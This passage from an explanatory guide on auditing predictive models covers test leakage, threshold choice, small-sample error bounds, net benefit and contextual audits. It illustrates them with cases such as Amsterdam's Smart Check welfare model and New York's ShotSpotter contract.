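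Moor and colleagues took several of these precautions. They drew random test sets of 10 percent from each database and kept them out of training, and their code calculated the scaling averages from the training portion alone. The files that record the split identify intensive care stays rather than patients, so an auditor would want to know whether one patient's stays could appear in both the training and test sets.

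Testing on other hospitals' databases is stronger protection. The published AUC fell from 0.846 on the databases each model was trained on to 0.761 on the others. Leakage could cause this drop, but so could ordinary differences between hospitals, so the drop alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

### When did someone set the threshold?

Developers can make a model meet almost any sensitivity target by choosing the threshold after seeing the test results. The housing team could raise the threshold until the model flagged exactly 85 of the 100 test households. This would guarantee a pass while keeping false alarms as low as possible. With next year's tenants, the same threshold would miss the target roughly half the time, even if those tenants were similar to the ones in the test.

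The usual remedy is to set the threshold on a separate batch of cases, then apply it once to the test set. To check whether a team did this, an auditor can compare the date the team added the threshold to the code with the date of the first test run. Software teams normally keep a dated history of changes. The sepsis project's public history, for example, lists 1,556 changes. If there is no record, the auditor can ask for a new test on fresh cases with the threshold fixed beforehand.

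To calculate a figure such as "precision at 80 percent sensitivity", evaluators have to use the test labels to find the threshold that gives exactly 80 percent. This is sensible for comparing models, but a hospital has to choose its threshold before it knows who will develop sepsis, so its actual sensitivity may be 70 or 88 percent.

### How much can a small test show?

The housing model found 90 of 100 households with filings, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 95 percent. That range includes the pass mark of 85 percent, so an office that wanted to be confident the model reaches it would need more cases. If the model found 900 of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 88 to 92 percent.

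Small samples caused a dispute in Ontario, where the government bought a Document Verification Service that lets residents prove their identity online. The service uses facial recognition to match the user's face and to check that a live person is in front of the camera. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined two test reports from the vendor. In the 2022 report, the vendor described its own test group of 214 people as "too small" and not diverse enough. The 2023 report covered the detection of fake faces, but only with people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

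Ontario's AI rules call for testing on representative data, but the ministry didn't challenge the vendor's reports and had no plan to run more representative tests or to monitor bias after launch.

Simple arithmetic shows why 214 is a small number. Suppose the system had made no errors at all in the test. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors among *n* randomly chosen people is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians commonly take as the upper limit the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

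$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The formula, known as the *rule of three*, uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 214 people, it gives 3/214, or about 1.4 percent.

| People tested, with no errors | Highest error rate still compatible with the test |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% |
| 214 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A service that wrongly rejected 1.4 percent of genuine users would reject 14,000 in every million. The ministry could learn almost nothing from a perfect result about a subgroup with only 20 people in the test, because a system that wrongly rejected 5 percent of that subgroup would still have a 36 percent chance of making no errors on those 20. The rule also assumes a random sample. The 214 people did not represent the population, so the 1.4 percent limit applies only to people like them.

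The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry lacked the evidence to know whether the service treats any group unfairly. That is enough to object to a launch, even though the auditor did not find unfair treatment. The ministry agreed with the recommendation to validate vendors' results. It said it had since included diverse users in a phased launch and kept in-person alternatives, but the auditor has not yet verified this.

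### Rerunning with other permissible settings

Evaluators often have several legitimate ways to score the same predictions. If the conclusion depends on which one they use, the auditor needs to report that, even when the original figure is correct.

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, measured how often this happens with software that extracts facts from documents. They froze the models' predictions so that only the scoring could change, then compared pairs of models on the difference in F1 between facts stated in one sentence and facts spread over several. For one pair, the first model's difference was 0.031 larger than the second's under the original reference labels, but 0.005 smaller under revised labels, which added facts that earlier annotators had missed. A gap of 0.005 is too small to distinguish from a tie, so it is safer to conclude that the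 first model's lead disappeared than that the order reversed.

The order reversed in 13 of 57 such checks. Ten reversals came from switching between a fixed threshold of 0.5 and each model's own method of setting one, three came from the reference labels, and none came from the scoring formula. This 23 percent rate can't be applied to published rankings, because the ten threshold cases repeat one kind of switch, the analysis was exploratory, and the team used retrained copies of the models that scored 3.6 to 10 points below the published versions. Auditors still have reason to check first how the threshold was set. In a sample of published papers on this task, two of the ten that the team could classify did not specify this.

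Lu and colleagues also prove that the order of two models can't reverse if one model's lead is larger than the combined amount by which their scores move when the setting changes. Suppose one vendor's housing model beats another's by 8 percentage points. If leaving out withdrawn filings moves the first score by 3 points and the second by 4, the first model must still be ahead. If the lead were only 5 points, the auditor would have to check the new order.

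They recommend declaring a tie whenever permissible settings disagree. But when they tried this on rankings of translation systems, 66 percent of the declared ties in one language pair and 88 percent in another were false. An office choosing between vendors might therefore treat a tie as a reason to collect more data rather than as proof that the two models are equally good.

Auditors can also change the inputs. Schwarz added random noise to the 59 vital signs and laboratory values in patient records, with a spread as large as each measurement's own. The AUC on databases the model had not learned from was 0.799 with the noise and 0.788 without it. Schwarz interprets this as resilience, but it could also be a warning sign that the model makes little use of those measurements. Its inputs also included which tests the hospital had performed and how often, and the experiment left those unchanged.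 If the model relies on them, it may partly be detecting doctors' suspicions, as Epic's first model seems to have done. The experiment covered only about 150 stays, so it would be worth repeating on more patients with the test counts removed.

### Two published accuracy claims

Companies also publish quality figures in advertisements, where customers can rarely see the test. Two US authorities have taken action over such claims.

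Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used its products and that it claimed the same rate for "critical" hallucinations. To interpret either rate, a hospital would need to know what counted as severe or critical, who looked for errors, and whether the 100,000 were summaries, sentences or something else. If they were summaries, then by the rule of three, reviewers would have had to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to support the claim. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check.

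The Texas attorney general considered the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the advertising may have broken the state's consumer-protection law. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the 2024 settlement lets Pieces have an outside auditor substantiate its metrics instead of disclosing what they mean. The agreement lasts five years. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and the settlement did not resolve whether it had. Disclosure would at least let a hospital's own auditor try to reproduce the rate.

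In the Workado case, the FTC could cite independent test results. Workado said its AI-text detector, which it advertised as 98 percent accurate, was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned it. CyberScoop reports that the company took the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and that the AI-written text in its training data came only from ChatGPT. A high score on academic abstracts would not justify a claim about marketing copy, so an auditor who traced the 98 percent figure back to its test set could have found the problem without running the detector.

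The 53 percent result from the independent tests needs the same scrutiny. The FTC's press release describes it as the accuracy on "general-purpose content", while its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes it as the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the detector classified correctly. If the test included equal amounts of human and AI writing, 53 percent is barely better than chance. If it included only AI writing, the figure is a sensitivity and does not measure how often the detector would wrongly flag a student's work. The advertised 98 percent looks unsupported on either reading.

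Under the final order of August 2025, Workado must keep the evidence behind any claim about how well its detectors work. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement, and must file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

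## How do auditors test a definition against the place where the model is used?

Even when the housing model's figures are correct, whether caseworkers should use it depends on facts outside the test file, such as how much is lost on a wasted call and what staff do with the list.

### Methods of challenge

Auditors have seven main ways to collect such facts, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

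| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate with another metric | Case-level results or the office's own records | Whether the verdict changes when the auditor counts what staff care about | Whether the recorded outcome is the right one |
| Compare with the simplest alternative | The same cases, sorted by a simple rule or by current practice | Whether the model adds anything | Whether either is good enough |
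| Score against a second label | Another record of the outcome for the same cases | Whether success on the proxy carries over | Which record is right when they disagree |
| Validate on local data | Recent local cases with known outcomes | Whether the figures hold for the people the office serves | How staff will react to the output |
| Observe users | Time on site and the staff's consent | How staff follow, ignore or work around the output | How common each habit is |
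| Run the model silently beside current practice | Live data and time for outcomes to arrive | Performance on real inputs, before alerts can change the outcome | Whether acting on the output helps |
| Run a live pilot | Staff, safeguards and a comparison group | Effects on decisions and perhaps on people's lives | Rare or slow harms |

The office's records are often better for a recalculation than the developers' test file because they show what happened after each alert. New York City's comptroller used police records this way to reassess ShotSpotter. But organisations keep records for their own purposes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California's reports on self-driving test cars, which list how often the automated driving disengaged. Companies chose their own routes and vehicles, so a low rate could mean good software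 or easy roads.

The housing office's call log could mislead an auditor in similar ways. An answered call does not always help a family, and a caseworker who makes 200 calls will log more successes than one who makes 50. Staff may also write down only the calls that went well. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect the records to the claim. It covers the capability, the outcome, how many opportunities there were for that outcome to occur, the setting, how people collected the data, and the comparator.

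A second label can be wrong too. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* recommends *symmetry*, a principle from the sociology of science that means examining competing measurements in the same way, as if either might be true or false. A survey of former tenants, for example, would miss families the interviewers couldn't trace. The auditor could calculate the model's sensitivity using each record, without assuming the survey is correct, and then investigate the households on which the records disagree.

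Silent trials can be difficult in practice because the auditor needs outcomes for the cases the model did not flag in order to count misses. The housing office can get these from the court. A welfare office that learns the outcomes of only the applications it investigates would also have to investigate a random sample of the unflagged ones.

A live pilot needs a comparison group. The housing office has enough staff to call only 150 of the 585 flagged households, so it could choose them by lottery and compare them with the other 435. Without calls, about 67 of the 435 would receive filings. If calls prevented a third of filings, about 15 of the 150 called households would receive them. That would be a large benefit, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the office would need to repeat the lottery before drawing a firm conclusion.

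### Net benefit

*Net benefit* puts correct flags and false alarms on one scale. The user first has to state *p*, the lowest risk at which they would act. Let *B* be the benefit of calling a household that is heading for a filing, and *C* the cost of calling one that isn't. At a risk of exactly *p*, the expected benefit of a call equals its expected cost:

$$pB = (1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C}{B} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

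An office that would call at a risk of 10 percent, but no lower, therefore treats a wasted call as one ninth as important as reaching a family. Net benefit uses this ratio to discount the false alarms, where *n* is the number of cases:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Calling nobody has a net benefit of zero. The table compares the housing model with calling everyone and with a hypothetical rule that lists the 300 households with two months of unpaid rent, 60 of which receive filings.

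| *p* | Wasted calls accepted per family reached | Model | Unpaid-rent rule | Call everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +0.0064 | +0.0047 | −0.0421 |
| 10% | 9 | +0.0035 | +0.0033 | −0.1000 |
| 15% | 5.7 | +0.0003 | +0.0018 | −0.1647 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.0034 | 0.0000 | −0.2375 |

At 10 percent, the model's 495 false alarms cancel out 55 of its 90 correct flags, which leaves 35 per 10,000 households, or +0.0035. At 20 percent, they cancel out about 124, more than the 90 correct flags, so an office that uses 20 percent would do better with no model, even though the list and its sensitivity are the same.

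Net benefit is zero when the two terms are equal:

$$\frac{TP}{FP} = \frac{p}{1-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = 15.4\%$$

The break-even value of *p* is the model's precision. The office should contact everyone if *p* is below about 0.1 percent, the share of unflagged households that receive filings (10 of 9,415). Contacting everyone might be reasonable if the office is sending a very cheap leaflet.

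The simple rule is harder to beat than doing nothing. The model finds 30 more families than the rule but raises 255 more false alarms, so it is better only if *p* is below 30/285, or 10.5 percent. At 10 percent, its advantage is equivalent to finding fewer than two more families per 10,000 households, which may not justify the cost of running it.

These figures apply to a fixed list. If the model's scores were accurate risk estimates and the office could raise the threshold to 20 percent, every household on the new list would have a risk of at least 20 percent, and the expected net benefit could not be negative. So before rejecting the model for the more cautious user, an auditor should check its calibration and find out whether the office can raise the threshold.

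The method also assumes that the office can act on every flag. If the office can make only 150 calls from the unranked list, net benefit at 10 percent falls from 0.0035 to about 0.0009. The method further assumes that all families benefit equally from a call and that the test cases have the same base rate as the city. It doesn't test whether calls work, because the user already assumed they do when choosing *p*.

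*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review by Van Calster and colleagues, explains that the formula's weights account for misses and correct negatives, which the formula seems to ignore. The benefit of a correct flag is the difference between finding a case and missing it, and the harm of a false alarm is the difference between acting needlessly and leaving the person alone.

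Other researchers prefer a measure called *expected cost*, which adds up misses and false alarms, each multiplied by its cost. It uses whichever threshold gives the lowest total, so it doesn't penalise a model that ranks people well for getting their risks wrong. This suits an office that will tune the threshold on local data. Net benefit is stricter and more suitable if users will read the score as a risk. Researchers also disagree about whether to divide net benefit by the base rate to compare populations, and whether to report confidence intervals for it.

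Choosing *p* is the hardest part in practice. For one ovarian cancer model, clinicians from different countries suggested values from 5 to 40 percent. A *decision curve* plots net benefit over the whole range, so no one has to pick a single value first. If the model beats the alternatives throughout, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the curves cross, as they do for the housing model, the auditor can show the office that it has to decide whether its *p* lies above or below the crossing point.

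### Two guides to choosing metrics in medicine

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for models that predict whether a patient has, or will develop, a condition. They tested whether each measure is *proper*, meaning that incorrect probabilities are not expected to score better than the correct ones. They also tested whether it either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures passed both tests, 14 passed one, and only F1 failed both.

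Accuracy shows why the first test matters. Suppose a woman has a 30 percent risk that her ovarian tumour is malignant, and her surgeons would choose more extensive surgery at a risk of 10 percent. A model that correctly gives her risk as 30 percent flags her, which counts as an error 70 percent of the time because the tumour is benign. A model that wrongly gives her risk as 5 percent does not flag her, which counts as correct 70 percent of the time. The second model therefore has higher expected accuracy, even though it would lead surgeons to undertreat her.

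The review shows the same effect with real data. ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk of malignancy before surgery, had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. But there were 23 percent more malignant tumours than it had predicted. When the reviewers corrected the risk estimates, the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy and most other summary measures of classification got worse, so a team that judged the update by accuracy would have rejected it.

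At a threshold of 10 percent, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, giving a net benefit of 0.44. Extensive surgery for every woman would have scored 0.43, because nearly half the tumours were malignant. The model's gain over that strategy was equivalent to about 13 more correctly treated women among the 894, with no extra unnecessary operations. An auditor should always ask for the net benefit of reference strategies, such as surgery for everyone, alongside the model's.

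An auditor can use the review as a checklist of missing evidence. It recommends that every report include the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome. An auditor can also use the review to question the housing office's pass mark of 85 percent sensitivity. The reviewers argue that a minimum sensitivity can require very different thresholds, depending on the base rate and the false positive rate. The pass mark therefore doesn't reflect a fixed view of how many wasted calls are acceptable.

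*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Methods*, 2024) presents a framework for choosing metrics by first describing the problem. It covers models that classify medical and biological images or locate objects in them. The user first completes a *problem fingerprint*, a structured list of everything about the task that affects the choice of metric. This includes the type of problem, the users' priorities, the objects in the image, the test data and the model's output. The user then follows decision trees from these answers to a set of metrics.

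Two tasks can need different metrics even if the same kind of neural network performs both. Planning radiotherapy requires the exact outline of an organ, while finding each cell's centre may be enough for tracking cells. The framework is meant to catch three kinds of mistake: treating the task as the wrong type of problem, choosing an unsuitable metric, and applying a suitable metric badly, for example by averaging over images when some patients have many more images than others.

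Although the fingerprint was made for images, an auditor could borrow several of its questions for the housing model.

| Fingerprint question, adapted | Answer at the housing office | What the auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What type of problem is it? | Choosing 150 households, although the developers tested a yes-or-no flag | A test of the ranking |
| Are some errors worse than others? | Yes, missing a family is worse than a wasted call | Net benefit or expected cost |
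| Does the share of cases in the test match the population? | Not if the developers used the balanced test set | Precision at a base rate of 1 percent |
| Do the cases fall into groups? | Yes, many households share a landlord | Results by landlord and wider error margins |

Seventy-three experts developed the framework through repeated surveys and workshops, and no more than 7 percent of them disagreed with any component in the final round. That is good evidence of agreement, but it doesn't prove that following the framework leads to better decisions. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known "best metric" to check the recommendations against.

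The two guides also differ over F-scores, which *Metrics Reloaded* still recommends for some tasks, even though five people worked on both. They differ partly because they cover different tasks. When a model searches a scan for lesions, there is no sensible way to count all the places where it correctly found nothing, so a metric that leaves out correct negatives, such as an F-score, is reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues expressly make no claims about such tasks. An auditor who cites either guide should check that it covers the model's task.

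### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used many of these methods on a model called Smart Check, which screened applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers normally decide which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model that would send them fewer applications, with real problems in a higher share of them. It also wanted to treat vulnerable groups fairly.

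Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which could include innocent mistakes on a form as well as fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation that analysed the model, says the city admitted that staff applied the label subjectively. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

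The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city's main measure of fairness was the share of people in each group who were wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated several other fairness measures for the original model.

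| Measure | Applicants without Dutch nationality | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's choice) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated people without Dutch nationality worse on the first three measures, but on the last, its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures also imply that about 60 percent of people without Dutch nationality and 47 percent of Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating in these data. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice, so the data were a poor guide to how the model would behave among ordinary applicants.

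The city also tested its existing process for bias, which few organisations do before launching a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people with a migration background. To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among applicants who had needed investigating, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and they did the reverse among applicants who had not. After this, the gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared.

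Internal tests also showed a 20 percent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public notice on a Dutch government website, the city said the model was fairer and more effective than staff and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The city had relied on the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework and completed data-protection and human-rights assessments. Several employees would check each flagged case before anyone made a decision.

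The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias had also reversed, with the model now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city said it had not examined.

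Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, because the training data contained a far larger share of investigation-worthy cases than the real population. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose half the training cases were investigation-worthy and the score was an accurate risk for that mix. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 56:44, or 1.27. If only 7 percent of real applications were investigation-worthy, an application with the same score would have odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or a risk of about 9 percent. Staff who took 0.56 to mean "more likely than not" would have been badly wrong. The 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true rate, but the risk would still be far below 50 percent if the true rate were somewhat different.

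A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the bias. The evidence of bias may also be weaker than it looks. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. That is 22 percent more women than men, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Lighthouse Reports has published the city's aggregate results, so an auditor could run this check on the actual numbers.

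The accounts disagree about the comparison group. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If that is right, the city had to compare the pilot with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have differed.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Groot Wassink told the council that a pilot with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy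 Deloitte.

The city's decision to stop the model was reasonable, but accuracy was a better reason for it than bias. The model was supposed to reduce investigations and had increased them. In the pilot, it was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers were, so stopping it returned applicants to a process with a similar problem. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made this objection. To answer it, the city would have needed to compare the size of the two biases, not just their direction.

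Some critics rejected the definition itself. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was "disproportionate". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The pilot could not have settled that question, because Smart Check's definition of success did not include those people.

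The investigation also offers a useful way to test a model on data that auditors cannot see. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. This method requires auditors to trust the auditee. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results, including the original split between training and test cases. An official auditor could reduce the risk by watching officials run the tests.

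### Audits with real inputs and real workflows

A model's error rates describe what happens to people only if staff follow its output. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* cites a study that found judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending, so audits of its scores revealed little about sentencing. In another study, caseworkers followed a child-welfare tool selectively and offset some of its racial bias, so audits of the tool alone overstated the bias.

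The paper proposes *contextual audits*, in which auditors produce inputs the way users do and judge the outputs by how people use them. Before taking any measurements, the auditors watch and interview users, read the system's documentation, and work through five steps. They identify what the system records and infers, how it represents people as data, and how the right answers were established. They then look for the assumptions behind those answers and consider how those assumptions could cause harm in this use.

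The researchers tried this on a motion-capture studio at New York University, where cameras track markers on a person's body and software estimates the skeleton underneath. They trained with the studio's staff for a day, then ran two weeks of experiments with 24 volunteers, following the staff's routines. The staff recalibrated the cameras if a figure on the screen looked distorted, but otherwise trusted the measurements without checking them another way.

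The researchers used this observation to decide what to test. Earlier developers had built such systems mostly on data from thin men, so a measurement could look right on the screen but be wrong for other bodies. The researchers compared the software's measurements with tape measurements across body size, sex and time, without assuming that either was correct. At the housing office, an auditor who sat with the caseworkers might find that they skip households with no mobile number. The relevant measure would then be the model's sensitivity among households that have one.

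Auditors can learn how people use a system through fieldwork, and use decision records to measure how often that use affects outcomes. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits several stages of a working public employment system together, using five years of real decisions to look for disparities between groups at each step of recruitment. An audit of the model alone would miss disparities that arise later, such as when the model recommends men and women equally but recruiters reject more of the recommended women.

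There is still little standard practice. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats the interaction between people and AI as a separate subject for audits and notes that there are no good benchmarks for it. The paper also argues that auditors should keep monitoring after launch, because users change their behaviour in response to a system. An auditor who observes only the first week at the housing office might see staff check every name, but would miss it if they stopped later.

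### When a pilot is too costly or risky

A pilot exposes people to the errors it is meant to count. For the housing office, a false alarm means a few wasted minutes, but in Amsterdam it could lead to an investigation and a delayed payment for someone with no other income.

Some errors are also too rare for a pilot to detect. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was no higher. Lin and colleagues also say that comparing severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. They describe a study that compared Waymo's crash record over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. At the human rate assumed here, a fatal crash would be unlikely over that distance.

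Auditors then have to rely on indirect evidence. They can count more frequent, less serious events, such as minor crashes, but these are a proxy for fatal crashes and need the same scrutiny as any other label. They can compare past results with a human benchmark if the roads, weather and reporting rules match. They can also recheck old cases without affecting anyone, as Amsterdam did before its pilot. That test gave the city useful warnings about the original model, but the corrected model still behaved differently with new applicants.

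A silent run on current cases is often the best next step, because some failures are visible before any outcomes arrive. Counting Smart Check's flags, for instance, required no investigations. If the city had set a limit of 7 percent, the share that caseworkers flagged, the model could have flagged at most about 112 of the pilot's 1,600 applications. A few weeks of silent running could have shown whether the model would exceed that limit, before the city investigated any applicants.

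## What happened when public auditors disputed the official measure?

New York's police had used ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, since 2015 and had recorded the result of each alert, so they could tell without a pilot how often it led officers to evidence of a shooting. But their contract with the vendor left those results out of the score. In Ontario, clinicians tested note-taking software before the province approved it for doctors. They found errors in the notes from every product that passed, but accuracy was worth less than 4 percent of the marks.

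### New York's formula for detecting gunfire

ShotSpotter has more than 2,000 acoustic sensors across the city's five boroughs. When they pick up a possible gunshot, an employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, listens to the recording, examines the sound wave and decides, ideally within a minute, whether it was gunfire. Reviewers dismiss most sounds. If they classify one as gunfire, the police receive an alert and send officers to the spot.

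The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that the police had paid $45.4 million for the system by mid-2023. From March 2022, the contract required the vendor to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas, apart from silenced and small-calibre weapons, and to locate it within 25 metres. This is a minimum sensitivity, like the housing office's 85 percent, but the formula for checking it was different:

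$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{published alerts}}{\text{published alerts} + \text{missed incidents} + \text{false negatives}}$$

Missed incidents are confirmed shootings that the sensors did not detect. False negatives are shootings that the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else. The numerator for sensitivity should include only alerts for real gunfire, but this formula includes every alert the vendor sent, so false alarms count as successes.

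In Manhattan in February 2022, the vendor sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed another 5:

$$\frac{105}{105+25+5} = 78\%$$

If the vendor had also sent 105 false alarms, the score would have risen to 210/240, or 87.5 percent. With 165 false alarms, it would have reached 90 percent, although the system would still have missed the same 30 shootings.

The audit contains no evidence that SoundThinking inflated its scores this way. Manhattan's alerts ranged from 95 to 153 a month in 2022, and the February score carried no penalty because the target took effect in March. But the contract did give the company an incentive to inflate its scores. If a borough fell below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter, the company owed the police two weeks' fees for that borough, which SoundThinking (2024) puts at about $23,000 for Manhattan. False alarms carried no penalty. A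 city could reasonably decide that missing a shooting is much worse than sending officers out for nothing, and give false alarms a small weight. But under this formula, each false alarm improves the score.

The formula probably also undercounts misses, because the police learn of a missed shooting only from a 911 call or a patrol. SoundThinking cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shots-fired incidents never reach 911. If missed gunfire went unreported at the same rate, Manhattan's 30 known misses would mean 120 to 150 actual misses, and the score would be 41 to 47 percent even if every alert were correct.

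The contract did catch some poor performance. Manhattan fell short of 90 percent in 8 months of 2022, and in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019. The vendor blamed street noise and dense buildings, and moved or replaced sensors in Harlem. The auditors confirmed that the police had deducted the credits they were owed for two quarters. In the first half of 2023, all five boroughs scored above 90 percent, so an auditor who only verified the figures would have reported that the system was improving.

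### What the auditors counted instead

The auditors examined the spreadsheet in which the police recorded what happened after each alert. The police count an alert as confirmed if there is a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest at the scene, a 911 call reporting a shooting, or evidence such as a gun, shell casings or video. They confirmed 20 percent of alerts in July 2022 and 17 percent that September. From January to June 2023, when the contract scores were above 90 percent everywhere, the police confirmed between 8 and 13 percent of alerts each month.

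| Result in June 2023 | Alerts | Share | Average time on the investigation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | Not included | Not included |
| Unconfirmed, with no evidence either way | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411.2 hours |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 15.7 hours |
| Total | 940 | 100% | | 426.9 hours |

The system's precision was 13 percent if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts was for gunfire, and 95 percent if all of them were. An unconfirmed alert may still have been for gunfire, so 13 percent is a lower bound, assuming that the confirmations were right.

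The police's estimate of unreported gunfire can roughly narrow the range. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had a matching 911 call. If people report 20 to 25 percent of gunfire to 911, between 356 and 445 alerts would be real, a precision of 38 to 47 percent. If they report only one shooting in eight, precision would be 76 percent. The method is fragile because callers can also mistake fireworks for gunfire. It may also be circular, since counting alerts without a matching call as unreported gunfire assumes that the alerts were right.

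Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a legal aid organisation that opposes the system, obtained the police's full spreadsheet through a public records request. Its December 2024 analysis covers 75,266 alerts since 2015. The police had confirmed 16.57 percent of them, so the months the auditors examined were not unusually bad. BDS also found that alerts rose by 200 to 250 percent around 4 July while the confirmed share fell. This is good evidence that reviewers let some fireworks through as gunfire, although people also fire guns in celebration. It doesn't justify BDS's description of the unconfirmed alerts as "largely false".

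The auditors calculated the 426.9 hours by assuming that one officer answered each alert, so the total doubles if two went. They measured the time until officers reported a result to the dispatcher, which may not be when the officers left. The police replied that officers already on patrol answer the alerts, without overtime. Spread over the month, the total is about 14 officer hours a day for the whole city.

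A more useful comparison is with the 33 confirmed shootings that nobody reported to 911, since the police might not otherwise have known about them. For each of these shootings, officers spent about 13 hours on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, and the vendor's annual fees of $7.3 million added roughly $18,500. The system would be better value if some of the unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, and one month may not be typical. But the city council could use these figures to debate whether the system is worth the money and officer time, which it could not do with a contract score of 90 percent.

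### Faster than a 911 call?

The police said the main benefit of ShotSpotter was speed. In publicly available figures, officers appeared to reach ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes sooner than 911 calls, but the 911 calls included all critical calls, such as robberies and burglaries. After the police commented on a first draft, the auditors compared response times for 943 alerts in June 2023 with those for 723 calls about shots fired outdoors. Officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a call, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds.

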